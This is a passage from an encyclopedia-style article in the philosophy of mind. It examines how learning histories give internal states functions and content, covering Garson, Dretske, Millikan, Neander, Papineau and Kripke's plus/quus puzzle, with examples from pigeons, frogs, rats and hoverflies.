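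#### Developmental mismatch

Garson's own objection to Wakefield uses the example of *Daphnia cucullata*, a small crustacean. If it grows up near predators, it develops a tough, helmet-shaped head that makes it hard to swallow. The helmet takes extra food to maintain, slows the animal down, and is more or less permanent. If someone then removes the predators, the helmet still burdens the animal but no longer protects it, although no part of the animal has malfunctioned. Garson calls this a *developmental mismatch*.

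Like a grown helmet, a learned disposition can become mismatched with an animal's surroundings. Richters and Hinshaw (1999) argued that intact mental processes can produce versions of many major mental disorders when a person's surroundings change sharply. Garson recounts their example of a boy who grows up in an abusive home and becomes aggressive, which helps him there. He later moves to a kind home and remains aggressive.

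Garson's main example is anxiety. People exposed to severe stress before birth or in early childhood are more susceptible to anxiety disorders as adults. One explanation is that this susceptibility is an adaptation, like the helmet, because constant watchfulness is useful to someone who will grow up in a dangerous world. Garson argues that if a genuine disorder *could* arise this way, then a disorder does not have to involve a dysfunction, and Wakefield's definition is wrong. He does not claim that the explanation is true.

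Wakefield considered two replies to the example of the aggressive boy. One is that the boy has a dysfunction after all. A mechanism that uses a child's early surroundings to prepare him for the wider world would have evolved when most families were fairly benign, so extreme abuse would set his personality by accident. Garson answers that the abuse is like a blindfold on someone with healthy eyes. He seems to be right, because the rarity of such abuse in our evolutionary past would show only that the mechanism was working in unusual conditions, not that it was broken.

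Wakefield's other reply is that the boy has neither a dysfunction nor a disorder. Garson suspects that this settles the matter by definition. But Wakefield offers his analysis as an account of how people actually use the word "disorder", and predicts that they will tend to stop calling a condition a disorder if they discover that it involves no dysfunction. He and his colleagues tested clinical judgements by giving descriptions of teenagers with the same antisocial symptoms to graduate students in mental health. The students tended to say that the teenager had no disorder when the symptoms were a useful response to present circumstances, such as abuse at home or local gangs, and that he had one when nothing suggested that the symptoms were useful.

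These results fit Wakefield's view, but Garson points out that the students did not judge a case of mismatch, in which symptoms were once useful and no longer are. Fagerberg objects that Wakefield's prediction requires only that people think something has gone wrong inside the person, in a vague sense. Someone might think that about the man who has feared dogs for thirty years and have no opinion about evolved functions. So even if everyone agreed that his phobia is a disorder, this would not tell us whether anything in him malfunctions. The philosopher Anya Plutynski, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Four Ways of Going Right*, makes the related argument that we can call an aspect of a mental illness functional in one sense and dysfunctional in another, provided that we keep the senses apart.

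Mismatches also make it harder to say whether conditions are Normal. The dog that bit the boy was dangerous, so conditions were Normal for the learning mechanism's immediate job of forming a fear. But learning to fear something helped our ancestors only if what they met later resembled what had hurt them. Because of the mismatch, conditions are no longer Normal for the mechanism's further job of protecting him.

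### A reasonable mistake

A traveller looks up the last train home in the railway's official timetable, which lists it at ten o'clock. The timetable has always been accurate before, but this time it contains a misprint, and the train leaves at nine. Her belief that the train leaves at ten is false, although she was reasonable to trust the timetable.

The traveller's belief-forming mechanisms are intact, but they have failed at what Millikan takes to be their function, producing true beliefs. On Millikan's theory, any false belief shows that something was not Normal, but not whether the fault was inside or outside the believer's head. Here the timetable was at fault. A brain injury that made the traveller misread a correct timetable would have been a fault inside her head.

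A false belief can turn out well. A traveller who misses the nine o'clock train because of a false belief is better off if that train breaks down in a tunnel. Garson and Papineau mention critics of teleosemantics who object that false beliefs, like true ones, sometimes help creatures reproduce. But one lucky error is not evidence of what beliefs are for, because their function depends on why belief-forming mechanisms spread in the past. The objection would be more serious if some kind of belief had regularly helped our ancestors because it was false.

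| | Is the learning mechanism intact? | Were the conditions Normal? | Does the result do what it is for? | Is the result good for the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon's habit | yes | no, because the food did not depend on what the bird did | no, if the habit is for getting food; but it has no such persistence function | no, though usually it only wastes effort |
| Drug habit | yes, at least at first | no, because the drug released dopamine without a biological reward | yes, if it is for getting the drug; no, if it is for getting biological rewards | no, and often it is very harmful |
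| Learned phobia | yes, in the cases at issue | yes when the person learned the fear, but not later among harmless things | it makes the person avoid the thing, but there is little danger to avoid | no |
| Reasonable false belief | yes | no, because the evidence was misleading | no, if beliefs are for being true | usually not, but it can be by luck |

Two theories based on proper function give different verdicts on the traveller because one is about knowledge and the other is about a form of justification. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga argued that a belief has warrant, the quality that turns a true belief into knowledge, only if it comes from properly working faculties that aim at truth and usually reach it in the surroundings they are in. He later added that the particular circumstances must be favourable too. The misprint makes the traveller's circumstances unfavourable,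 so she would not have known when the train left even if a delay had made it leave at ten. In "Epistemic Entitlement" (2012), Peter Graham argued that a belief has a form of justification if the process behind it has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is working as it did when it acquired that function, even if the surroundings are unsuitable. The traveller's reading and trust in timetables are working as usual, so Graham's account implies that her belief is justified. Plantinga's verdict is compatible with this, because a person can be justified in believing something that she does not know.

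## Dretske's claim that learning gives internal states their content

The traveller's belief could be false only because it had a content, that the last train leaves at ten. If functions explain content, an account of how learning gives a state its function should also help explain what the state represents. The American philosopher Fred Dretske developed three versions of this idea in the 1980s. In 1981 he argued that a state gets its content from what it came to respond to during a period of learning. In 1986 he argued that content is determinate only in a creature that can go on learning. By 1988 he was arguing that learning gives a state control over movement because of what the state indicates, and that this is how content comes to explain behaviour.

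### Indication

All three versions start from natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. Dretske called this relation *indication* and defined it strictly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his later definition, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if C in fact obtains and

P(C | R) = 1, given certain fixed background conditions.

With the background fixed, R guarantees C. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a fuel gauge, whose reading indicates that some fuel is left only if, given that reading, the probability that some is left is one.

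A lower threshold, such as 0.9, would have strange results. Suppose a signal makes it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is heavy. The signal would indicate that the ball is red and that it is heavy, but it might not indicate that it is red *and* heavy, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Information could also disappear along a chain of signals even if every link met the threshold. Dretske also wanted to keep the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

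Patrick Suppes objected, in a commentary called *Probability and information* (1983), that some errors will persist whatever we do to eliminate them. If so, it seems that nothing ever indicates anything. Dretske answered that what something indicates is relative to background conditions that we hold fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly weaken, for example, but we treat it as fixed when we work out what the pointer indicates. He admitted that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about which conditions we hold fixed. That is awkward for a theory of content, because a state's content should not depend on anyone's choice.

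The connection must also be lawful. If two rooms happen to be equally warm, a thermometer in one room does not indicate the temperature of the other, because its reading does not depend on the temperature there.

Dretske had to add something to indication to explain belief, because beliefs can be false and indication, like all natural meaning, cannot.

### The learning period

A blue patch on a map means that there is water at that spot, even if the map-maker made a mistake and the spot is dry. Dretske's explanation is that map-makers give blue ink the function of carrying information about water, and a particular patch can fail to perform that function. People don't assign functions to nerve cells, but he thought that learning could.

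Suppose adults teach a child what a bird is by showing her birds and other things and correcting her mistakes. If the teaching succeeds, she develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds, so she has misrepresented the aeroplane as a bird.

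Dretske also explained why a child who learns about water does not acquire a concept of oxygen instead, even though all water contains oxygen. If we show the child rust or air, which also contain oxygen, she will not call them water, so she had not learned to respond to oxygen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor criticised this account in 1984, arguing that there is no principled distinction between still learning and having learned. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for some time before their usage settles, and learning may never stop. Dretske allowed that later experience may refine the child's concept. But his theory needs a definite end to learning, because a response to an aeroplane before that point helps determine the state's content, while the same response afterwards is an error.

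Fodor also objects that the disjunction problem returns even if learning ends at a precise moment. Suppose a child finishes learning what dogs are, and a minute later a fox triggers her "dog" state. The fox would have triggered the same state if she had seen it while she was still learning, so we could just as well say that she learned to respond to dogs *or foxes*.

Dretske would find this hard to resist, because he excluded oxygen by asking how the child would respond to things that were not part of her training. She would respond to a fox by taking it for a dog. His own aeroplane example has the same difficulty, unless the child would have responded differently to an aeroplane during her training.

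Dretske could reply that the absence of foxes was a background condition. This may work for a child who learns about dogs on an island without foxes and later moves away, but not for one who never met the foxes in the next field. Dretske held that seeing Jimmy come through the door does not give us the information that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin brother, even if the twin rarely comes home at that hour. By the same standard, the second child's state never carried the information that something was a dog.

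Another reply is that the teacher meant the child to learn about dogs, not about dogs or foxes. But the teacher's intentions have content too, so this reply explains content by appealing to content. Many animals also learn without a teacher. Eating a poisonous berry can correct an animal as effectively as a parent can, but only for mistakes the animal has made, and no animal meets every look-alike.

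### The bacterium's magnet

In a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation", Dretske tried to explain error through function. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. The ringing does not indicate that someone has pressed the button, because nobody has. We still take it to mean this, since the bell's function is to signal when someone is at the door. Dretske called this *functional meaning*. The bell gets its function from people, so Dretske looked for natural functions that could play the same role, and suggested that they come from an organism's biological needs.

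Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In northern seas, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so the magnets direct the bacterium down into mud and water with relatively little oxygen, which is poisonous to it. But a bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water that kills it. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free surroundings, this seems to be a simple natural case of misrepresentation.

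Dretske saw that we could instead describe the magnets' function as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. The bar magnet changed that direction, so the magnets indicated it correctly, and the bacterium died only because the field no longer led to safety. The bacterium's evolutionary history does not seem to favour either description. The magnets guided ancestral bacteria to oxygen-free surroundings by responding to the field, so selection for guiding them there was also selection for responding to the field.

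This is the same difficulty as with the dog and its image on the retina. Philosophers call it the problem of distal content. The theory has to explain why a state represents a distant condition and not a nearer one through which the creature detects it. Even if bacteria represent nothing, people clearly represent distant things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who represented only the light from a chair would not try to walk over and sit on it.

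Having two senses is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the bacterium also had a light sensor, and that either magnetic north or dim light could put it into the state that sends it downwards. The state could then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Adding more senses would only lengthen this list of alternatives.

### Learning ever new cues

Dretske's solution was that a creature's internal states can have determinate content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. Imagine a small bird that hides from hawks. In spring it recognises a hawk only by its outline. In summer it learns the hawk's cry, and by autumn it also hides when it hears other birds' alarm calls. The cues that trigger its "hawk" state have changed twice and may change again, but they are always signs of a hawk. Dretske concluded that such a state has the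 function of indicating the hawk, because there is no fixed list of nearer conditions that it could have the function of indicating instead.

In Dretske's 1981 theory, errors were possible only after learning had stopped. His 1986 theory relies on the possibility of further learning to make content determinate, so it no longer matters that we cannot say when learning ends.

Barry Loewer questioned in 1987 whether Dretske had solved the problem. One reason for doubt is that an animal's senses and brain limit which cues it can learn to use. There is therefore a list, perhaps an enormous one, of all the cues that could ever come to trigger the internal state, and this list does not change as the animal learns. Perhaps the state's function is to indicate that something on this list is present.

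A defender of Dretske could reply that a cue on the list triggers the state only after it has accompanied hawks in this bird's experience, so we have to mention hawks to explain which cues the bird uses at any given time. But perhaps the bird learned to respond to the cry because it heard the cry while seeing the outline. Then "whatever has accompanied that outline" would describe its learning equally well, and the outline is just the kind of nearer condition that Dretske wanted to exclude. Whatever teaches the bird must also reach it through its senses, so the problem may recur however the bird learns.

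A more recent debate is about whether content requires learning. Peter Schulte argued that perception has distal content because of *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perceptual state steady while the stimulation changes. For example, when a friend walks away, her image on the retina shrinks, but she does not seem to shrink because the visual system takes her distance into account. Garson criticised this explanation and suggested one closer to Dretske's. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte defends his explanation against Garson's alternative.

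If constancy mechanisms are enough, an animal that cannot learn could still represent distant objects, since such a mechanism may be innate. But an innate mechanism responds to a fixed range of stimulation, so there is again a fixed list of nearer conditions that the state might represent. Schulte therefore needs a reason to say that the state represents the friend's size rather than a long list of images and distance cues. An obvious reason is that her size is a single property, whereas the items on the list have little else in common. If this is a good reason, it should apply equally to the hawk and its cues. Learning would then be only one way of connecting many cues to a state.

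In a 1989 book, Dan Lloyd had already proposed a theory of representation that rejects Dretske's appeal to learning. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) explains that the theory still resembles Dretske's 1986 proposal in using several input channels. Lloyd's example is Squint, an imaginary device that moves towards light. It has two light sensors with overlapping fields of view and moves forward only when both fire. Roughly, Lloyd says that Squint's internal state represents the single event most likely to have set off both sensors, which is a light in the area of overlap. Two lights in different places could also set them off, but Lloyd does not count the pair as a single natural event.

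Aizawa argues that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign the wrong contents. Lloyd's exclusion of the two lights also depends on distinguishing natural from artificial events, much as the defence of constancy mechanisms depends on treating size as a single property and the images as a mere list. It would be better to explain why biological functions follow such distinctions.

Even if Dretske's argument rules out the nearer cues, it may not allow for error. It requires the bird's state to indicate hawks throughout its life, but a state that indicates hawks cannot occur without a hawk present. If a passing pigeon could have triggered the state all along, it never indicated hawks. Slater's dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning and to constant natural meaning does not show how misrepresentation is possible under the laws of nature. Buckner,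 in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds that theories that base content on evolution or past learning have a similar difficulty in giving states determinate contents while also allowing those states to be wrong.

Part of the trouble comes from the requirement of certainty, which Millikan's theory does not have. On her view, a state can represent a hawk even if it never guaranteed that one was present, as long as it corresponded to the presence of hawks often enough in the past to benefit the systems that used it.

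### How content could explain behaviour

Dretske worried that the content of brain states might be irrelevant to what they cause, just as the meaning of a soprano's words is irrelevant when her high note shatters a glass. If a state's electrical and chemical properties are enough to move the muscles, it is unclear what difference its content makes. He tries to answer this question in his 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*.

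The answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause. When a room gets cold, its thermostat turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the furnace comes on at that moment. But if an electrician had wired the thermostat differently, the same fall might have turned on a fan. The electrician's work is a *structuring cause*, because it explains why cold turns on the furnace rather than something else.

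Dretske later applied this distinction to a bird that learns to avoid a butterfly:

1. The bird sees a monarch butterfly, which puts its brain into a certain state. It eats the monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits.
2. As a result, its brain changes so that the same state now makes the bird fly away.
3. The next day it sees a viceroy, a butterfly that looks very like a monarch. The viceroy produces the state, and the bird flies away.

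Dretske assumed that the viceroy was good to eat. Biologists now think that many viceroys taste bad, but we can suppose that this one does not. The sight of the viceroy is the triggering cause of the bird's flight, and the earlier learning is the structuring cause. Dretske thought that what the bird's internal state indicated was essential to that learning. The bird's brain connected the state to flight because the state indicated the kind of butterfly that had made the bird ill.

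Dretske called this process *recruitment*. Learning gives an internal state control over a movement because of what the state already indicates. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating this, so it can misrepresent when something else triggers it. Dretske also regarded behaviour as the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement. Explaining the bird's behaviour therefore means explaining why this state makes it fly away, and part of the explanation is what the state indicated when the bird learned.

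This gives content a role that the soprano's words lack, but it does not solve the problem of look-alikes. If there were viceroys in the area when the bird ate the monarch, the bird's internal state did not indicate monarchs, because a viceroy would have produced it too. At best it indicated a butterfly with a certain pattern on its wings. The viceroy has that pattern, so the bird does not misrepresent the viceroy, even though it avoids an insect it could have eaten.

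It is also doubtful that learning recruits the state because of what it *indicates*. Indication requires a lawful connection, but an animal can learn from one bad experience, as Miller and Domjan's rats did. The bird's brain changed because illness followed the state on that occasion. It would presumably have changed in the same way if the illness had followed by coincidence, just as the rat avoids soap even if an infection made it ill.

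Dretske could reply that animals benefit from this kind of learning only because their states usually indicate things that matter to them. This is plausible, but it helps explain why the learning mechanism evolved, whereas he wanted to explain an individual animal's behaviour through its own experience. His claim is more convincing when learning takes many trials. A state that often occurred without reward would probably gain control of the movement more slowly, or not at all, so the reliability of the connection would affect what the animal learns during its life.

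### The price for innate states

In 1981 Dretske allowed that some concepts might be innate. His 1986 proposal makes this view hard to maintain, because it seems to imply that perceptual states that do not depend on learning lack determinate content. Suppose a newly hatched chick pecks at a painted dot. We may want to say that it has mistaken the dot for a grain, but the chick has not yet learned any new ways to recognise grain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a problem for the theory, and adds that some psychologists think humans have innate concepts.

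The requirement may be less strict than it looks, because Dretske asked only that the creature be *able* to learn new cues. The chick can do this, so its innate "grain" state might qualify if later experience could connect it to new signs of grain. But an innate state that always responds to the same kinds of stimulation would still not qualify, and some states early in visual processing may be like this.

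By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on determinate content, but he still held that only learning produces the kind of content that can explain behaviour. One of his examples was a moth that dives when it hears a bat. The moth has an internal state that indicates a bat is near and makes it dive, but its genes connected that state to the dive. It would still dive at the same sound if all the bats had vanished before it hatched. Dretske concluded that what the state indicates in this moth's life does not explain why it makes the moth dive.

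An obvious objection is that the state's content explains the dive through natural selection, because ancestral moths with this connection escaped bats. Dretske replied with an example from Sober. If a school admits only children who can already read, its policy explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, selection may explain why so many moths have this connection without explaining why this moth has it. Cummins made a similar claim about an organism's parts. Neander disagreed, arguing that when selection acts over many generations, it affects which new combinations of genes are likely to arise, and so helps to explain the traits of individuals. If she is right, there is less reason to treat the moth differently from a bird that learned to avoid monarchs.

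The distinction has odd consequences even if Dretske is right about selection. Suppose one bird avoids monarchs because a monarch once made it ill, and another has avoided them from birth. Both birds may have a state that indicates monarchs and makes the bird fly away. On the 1988 theory, what the state indicates explains only the first bird's behaviour. Dretske accepted this kind of result because he thought an innate response has causes but the animal does not perform it for a reason.

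Throughout these changes, he held that indication is the raw material of content and that error becomes possible when a state acquires the function of indicating something. He dropped the learning period with a definite end and later, it seems, the general requirement that a creature with determinate content be able to learn new cues. In a 1995 book he said that natural selection gives sensory experiences their functions of indicating, while learning gives beliefs theirs. This division suits concepts of new things such as trams, and Roloff cites Dretske's 1986 paper for the objection that evolution cannot account for such concepts. But sensory experience still has the bacterium's problem, because selection for seeing solid objects was also selection for responding to the light that comes from them.

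## How far a learning history settles what a state represents

An apple and the light it reflects belong to the same causal chain, and Dretske's difficulty was to explain why a state represents one and not the other. A creature's history can leave the content of its states open in other ways too. Two properties may always have occurred together, as redness and sweetness might in the only berries an animal has come across. A behaviour may have had a series of useful results, such as getting food, digesting it and having offspring. Or two rules may fit every case so far but give different answers in the next one. Learning sometimes settles what evolution left open, but it can also add a new uncertainty.

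### What the frog's eye tells it to catch

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. An internal state connects its eyes with its tongue, and philosophers still disagree about what this state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the problem as Fodor posed it in 1990. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies was then as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. Now suppose someone flicks a black pellet past the frog and it snaps. The frog has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. Fodor objected that if what the state represents depends on which description we choose, a theory that bases content on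 function has not explained content as a natural fact.

Millikan's answer starts with the part of the frog that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Here the consumer is the system that fires the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. In the past it fed frogs only when the state occurred in the presence of something they could digest, so the state represents frog food. It does not represent flies as such, since any other digestible insect would have done as well, or dark specks, since a speck with no food value never helped a frog.

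Neander looked instead at the part that *produces* the state. Natural selection can favour a detector only for responses that it makes. Frogs' eyes respond to size, darkness and movement, and have never responded to nutritional value. Neander therefore held that the state represents something small, dark and moving, and that a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen the pellet correctly. On her account, a frog can still misrepresent. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

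Both answers have awkward consequences. An infected fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. If the content includes everything that past success required, it seems to be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of detecting this condition only if something that reached the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing did. But a small dark shape is a sign of food only because most such shapes in a frog's surroundings are edible. If most edible insects are also healthy, the same shape is nearly as good a sign of healthy food.

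Neander's answer makes it hard to see how a simple animal could represent what matters to it. Millikan asked how a tortoise could think there is food in a certain direction, given that nobody can see nutritional value. Neander could reply that her own account describes vision. Scientists who study vision generally hold that the brain represents the surface features of objects before any deeper properties. But on Millikan's account, a frog would represent the deeper property without representing the surface.

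Paul Pietroski made a similar complaint in 1992 with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan accepted that on her theory the state represents something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski found this not credible, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag.

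The example favours Pietroski more if each kimu has to *learn* to climb the hill. The pleasure of seeing red, not the snorf, would then explain why a particular kimu kept climbing. If learning creates functions directly, the function of the kimu's habit would be to let it see something red, whatever the evolutionary history of the pleasure. So an animal's own learning can support a different content from the one its ancestry supports.

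Some philosophers think the frog's state has no single content. Papineau once doubted that the states of creatures without beliefs and desires have determinate content, though he later abandoned that view. Bergman argued in 2021 that we can tolerate the frog's indeterminacy because it resembles ordinary vagueness, and that we have good reasons not to expect the same indeterminacy in human beliefs. Indeterminacy would explain why the argument about frogs has gone on for so long.

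### Twenty meals

Garson and Papineau's rat, which learned from its meals that red things are edible, raises the same question as the frog. They point out that the connection that survived in its brain represents edible things on Millikan's approach and red things on Neander's. Learning doesn't remove this disagreement, but it changes the evidence. Natural selection acted on the frog's detector across vast numbers of frogs in many ponds, where some dark specks were surely not food. The rat may have learned from a handful of meals in one place. Two properties are more likely to have always occurred together in a short history, although an individual can also encounter separately things that always occurred together in its ancestors' surroundings.

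Much depends on whether the properties ever occur separately, as a made-up example shows. Two rats, A and B, each come across twenty things. Each rat has one internal state that responds to red and another that responds to a certain smell, which all the edible things have and none of the others do. Either state could come to control eating.

| | Red and edible | Red and inedible | Blue and edible | Blue and inedible |
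|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rat B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Rat A gets ten meals from ten attempts whether it eats whatever is red or whatever has the smell, so the rewards cannot explain why one state rather than the other took control of its eating. Rat B also gets ten meals from ten attempts if it goes by smell, but if it goes by colour, it gets only eight meals from ten attempts and misses two more. Smell works better for B because redness and edibility don't match in four of its twenty trials.

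Rat B learns from all four of those trials only if it experiments. If it goes by colour from the start, it will find out that two of the red things were inedible, but it will never find out that two of the blue things were edible.

Suppose that rat C has no sense of smell and comes across the same twenty things as B. Colour is still a useful guide, since eight of the ten red things are edible and only two of the ten blue ones are. C's "red" state therefore comes to control its eating. On Millikan's approach, the state represents edible things and was wrong twice, while on Neander's it represents red things and was right every time. Separating the properties can settle which cue a rat has learned to use, but not whether its state represents the cue or what the cue is a sign of.

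### Two pigeons with the same training

In 1961 the American psychologist George Reynolds put two pigeons in the same position as rat A, using a procedure described in *La atención en el pichón después de 50años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015). For three minutes at a time, a pigeon faced a key showing either a white triangle on a red background or a white circle on a green background. Pecking the key brought food at unpredictable intervals averaging three minutes when it showed the triangle on red, but never when it showed the circle on green. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the birds the triangle, the circle, plain red and plain green separately.

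One pigeon pecked mainly at the triangle and the other mainly at plain red. Neither pecked much at the circle or at plain green. During training, red and the triangle had always appeared together, so the rewards didn't favour either one, and nobody could have told from the birds' success which one each bird was using.

The two birds' states could have the same content because the birds had the same training, or different contents because the birds respond to different things. Millikan's approach supports the same content. The pecking system can feed the bird only if pecking produces food, so both birds' states represent that food is available here, and the birds merely have different ways of telling. Neander's approach supports different contents, since one bird's state responds to red and the other's to a triangle.

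Neander, however, asks which response the selection process favoured. She does not simply read content off what each bird now does, since that would bring back the state that means "dog or fox". The two birds saw the same displays and had the same chances of reward, but the rewards may have strengthened a connection from red in one brain and from the triangle in the other. The later test is *evidence* of what happened during training, but it does not determine the content. If a blow to the head made the second pigeon start pecking at green, that would change its dispositions but not its history, so Neander could still say that it was mistaking green for red.

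Reynolds's test is rather weak evidence. He tested only two birds and did not explain why they differed. In *Attention in the pigeon*, Wilkie and Masson (1976) trained pigeons on the same pairs of shapes and colours. According to Vila and Monroy, these pigeons favoured colour, as did those in an earlier study by Farthing and Hearst. But when Wilkie and Masson rewarded the birds for responding to the separate parts and measured how quickly they learned, they found that both shape and colour could control the pecking. So a bird that ignores a triangle in one test may still have learned something about triangles. In a 1979 study, Kendall and Mills found that pigeons pecked less at the rewarded colour when the unrewarded shape appeared on top of it, which would be surprising if the birds had ignored shape.

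*Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) gives more detailed evidence that equally successful learners can rely on different cues. Six pigeons learned to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category, while each of the other four usually did. All six birds reached 90 per cent accuracy, the fastest in five days and the slowest in thirty-six. The experimenters then tested them with some circles missing and used a mathematical model to estimate how widely each bird spread its attention, on a scale from 0 (relying on one circle only) to 1 (relying on all five equally). The birds' scores ranged from 0 to 0.87. This is a looser parallel to Reynolds's experiment, because the cues did not coincide perfectly and the birds did not all see the same patterns.

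Testing can also change what an animal has learned. Two of Castro's birds never pecked at the fully reliable circle in the first days of training. They began only after tests in which the circles appeared in new combinations, and Castro and colleagues think the tests were crucial. So when an experimenter separates two properties to find out which one an animal has been using, the animal may learn the difference from the test itself.

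When reward does not favour either property, something else must determine which one the learner relies on. Vila and Monroy adapted Reynolds's experiment for students, who had to escape a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen by finding a hidden spot. A coloured symbol and the corner of a triangle both marked the spot. All four students in the first experiment relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment, which changed one physical feature of the symbols, the corner had more influence. How noticeable each cue is may therefore matter as much as the history of reward, and a theory that explains content by reward alone would omit this factor.

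Much of the dispute between Millikan and Neander disappears once an animal has learned several signs of the same thing, like Dretske's bird, whose signs of a hawk change. If many signs of food come to produce a single state that makes a rat eat, that state is more plausibly about food than about a list of signs. Neander offered her theory only for sensory states, so she could agree and say that separate, earlier states represent the individual signs. The frog is difficult partly because a single state has to represent both the sign and the food.

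### Food, nourishment and fitness

Even if we settle on "food", a feeding behaviour also nourishes the animal and helps it reproduce, and natural selection favoured it for all of these results, just as it favoured hearts for beating, circulating blood and carrying nutrients. A state that controls feeding might therefore be about food, nourishment or reproduction.

Papineau proposed in 1998 that content depends on an item's *specific* function. To find it, we divide a system into smaller and smaller parts until the item appears as a single undivided part. The immediate effect of that part is its specific function. On this account, the heart's specific function is to beat, because its further effects also depend on the blood and vessels. Papineau applied the idea to desires. A desire for food leads a person to eat, then absorb nutrients and become more likely to survive and reproduce. But the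 desire's specific function is only to get the food, so its content is food.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether this proposal fully solves the problem. It excludes results that come too late, but it is less clear that it excludes those that come too early. The most immediate effect of a desire for food seems to be some movement of the body. Papineau could answer that producing a particular movement is not the desire's function, since a hungry person may open a fridge or pick up a telephone, depending on what she believes. This answer works for creatures with beliefs and desires, but not for a pigeon whose state just makes it peck. In 2016 Papineau therefore applied the idea to the whole system that produces and uses a state. If the specific function of the pigeon's system is to get food, the state represents whatever condition ensures that pecking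 will get food.

Learning also lets us rule out distant ends. A pigeon learns to peck a key within a few sessions, long before the food could affect how many offspring it has, and a pigeon that never breeds learns just as well. Reproduction therefore doesn't explain why *this* bird's pecking increased, although it helps to explain why pigeons can learn. The usual benefits of digestion also come too late to explain learning within a single session, but delay doesn't rule them out in principle, since the rat that avoided soap learned from an illness that began hours after its meal.

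But learning also introduces more immediate ends, since the taste of the grain may be enough to strengthen the habit. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value. Like the cocaine habit, this one may have two conflicting functions, getting something sweet and getting nourishment, and it achieves only the first. The state that makes the rat press the lever could therefore represent either "something sweet is available" or "food is available", and only the second would be false.

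Other desires have no history of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions John, who wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, and people who want the weather to be sunny, which their wanting cannot bring about. Papineau could say that such desires get their content from the concepts in them, which got theirs from more ordinary desires and beliefs. The content of the whole desire would then not come from a function of the whole desire. If Kingsbury is right that functions do not combine as meanings do, it is hard to see how else Papineau could explain the content of John's desire.

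### Plus and quus

A rule covers cases that nobody has yet met, so no finite history can contain everything the rule requires. Saul Kripke turned this observation into a puzzle in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and Millikan tried to solve it. Imagine a woman who has often added numbers, but only numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, going by what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. According to the sceptic, she has always meant *quus*, which Kripke defined as follows:

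x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her previous answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The question is what makes it true that she meant one and not the other, not how she or anyone else could know which she meant.

She might say that she gave herself general instructions, such as to count the two groups together. But she has used the words or images in those instructions only a limited number of times too, so the sceptic can reinterpret them in the same way. Further instructions for understanding the first ones would need instructions of their own.

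Her past disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle what she meant either. People are also disposed to make mistakes, especially in long sums, and some numbers are too large for anyone to think about. If she meant whatever function matched her dispositions, her mistakes would all be correct answers for that function.

Kripke took Wittgenstein to conclude that there is no fact about what someone meant by "plus". Millikan thinks agreement with others cannot explain truth, so on her view the missing standard cannot come from the fact that other people would all say 68 + 57 is 125. In jackstraws, players try to remove sticks from a pile without moving the rest. A player who disturbs the pile has failed, even if everyone present plays by the same rules and makes the same mistake. Similarly, someone can speak a language perfectly and still say something false.

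### A rule that no fly has ever thought of

Millikan's own solution begins with the hoverfly. A male hovers in one place and darts after any female that passes. He does not chase her from behind, but accelerates in a straight line to a point where their paths will meet. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about 0.7 metres, and they fly at about 8 metres per second. Since his own acceleration is also roughly constant, he can work from nothing but the image of the female on his retina. The biologists Collett and Land found that he follows this rule, with angles in degrees and angular velocity in degrees per second:

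turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180

For example, if the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, we subtract 10 from 60 and then 180 from 50. The result is −130, so the fly turns 130 degrees in the opposite direction.

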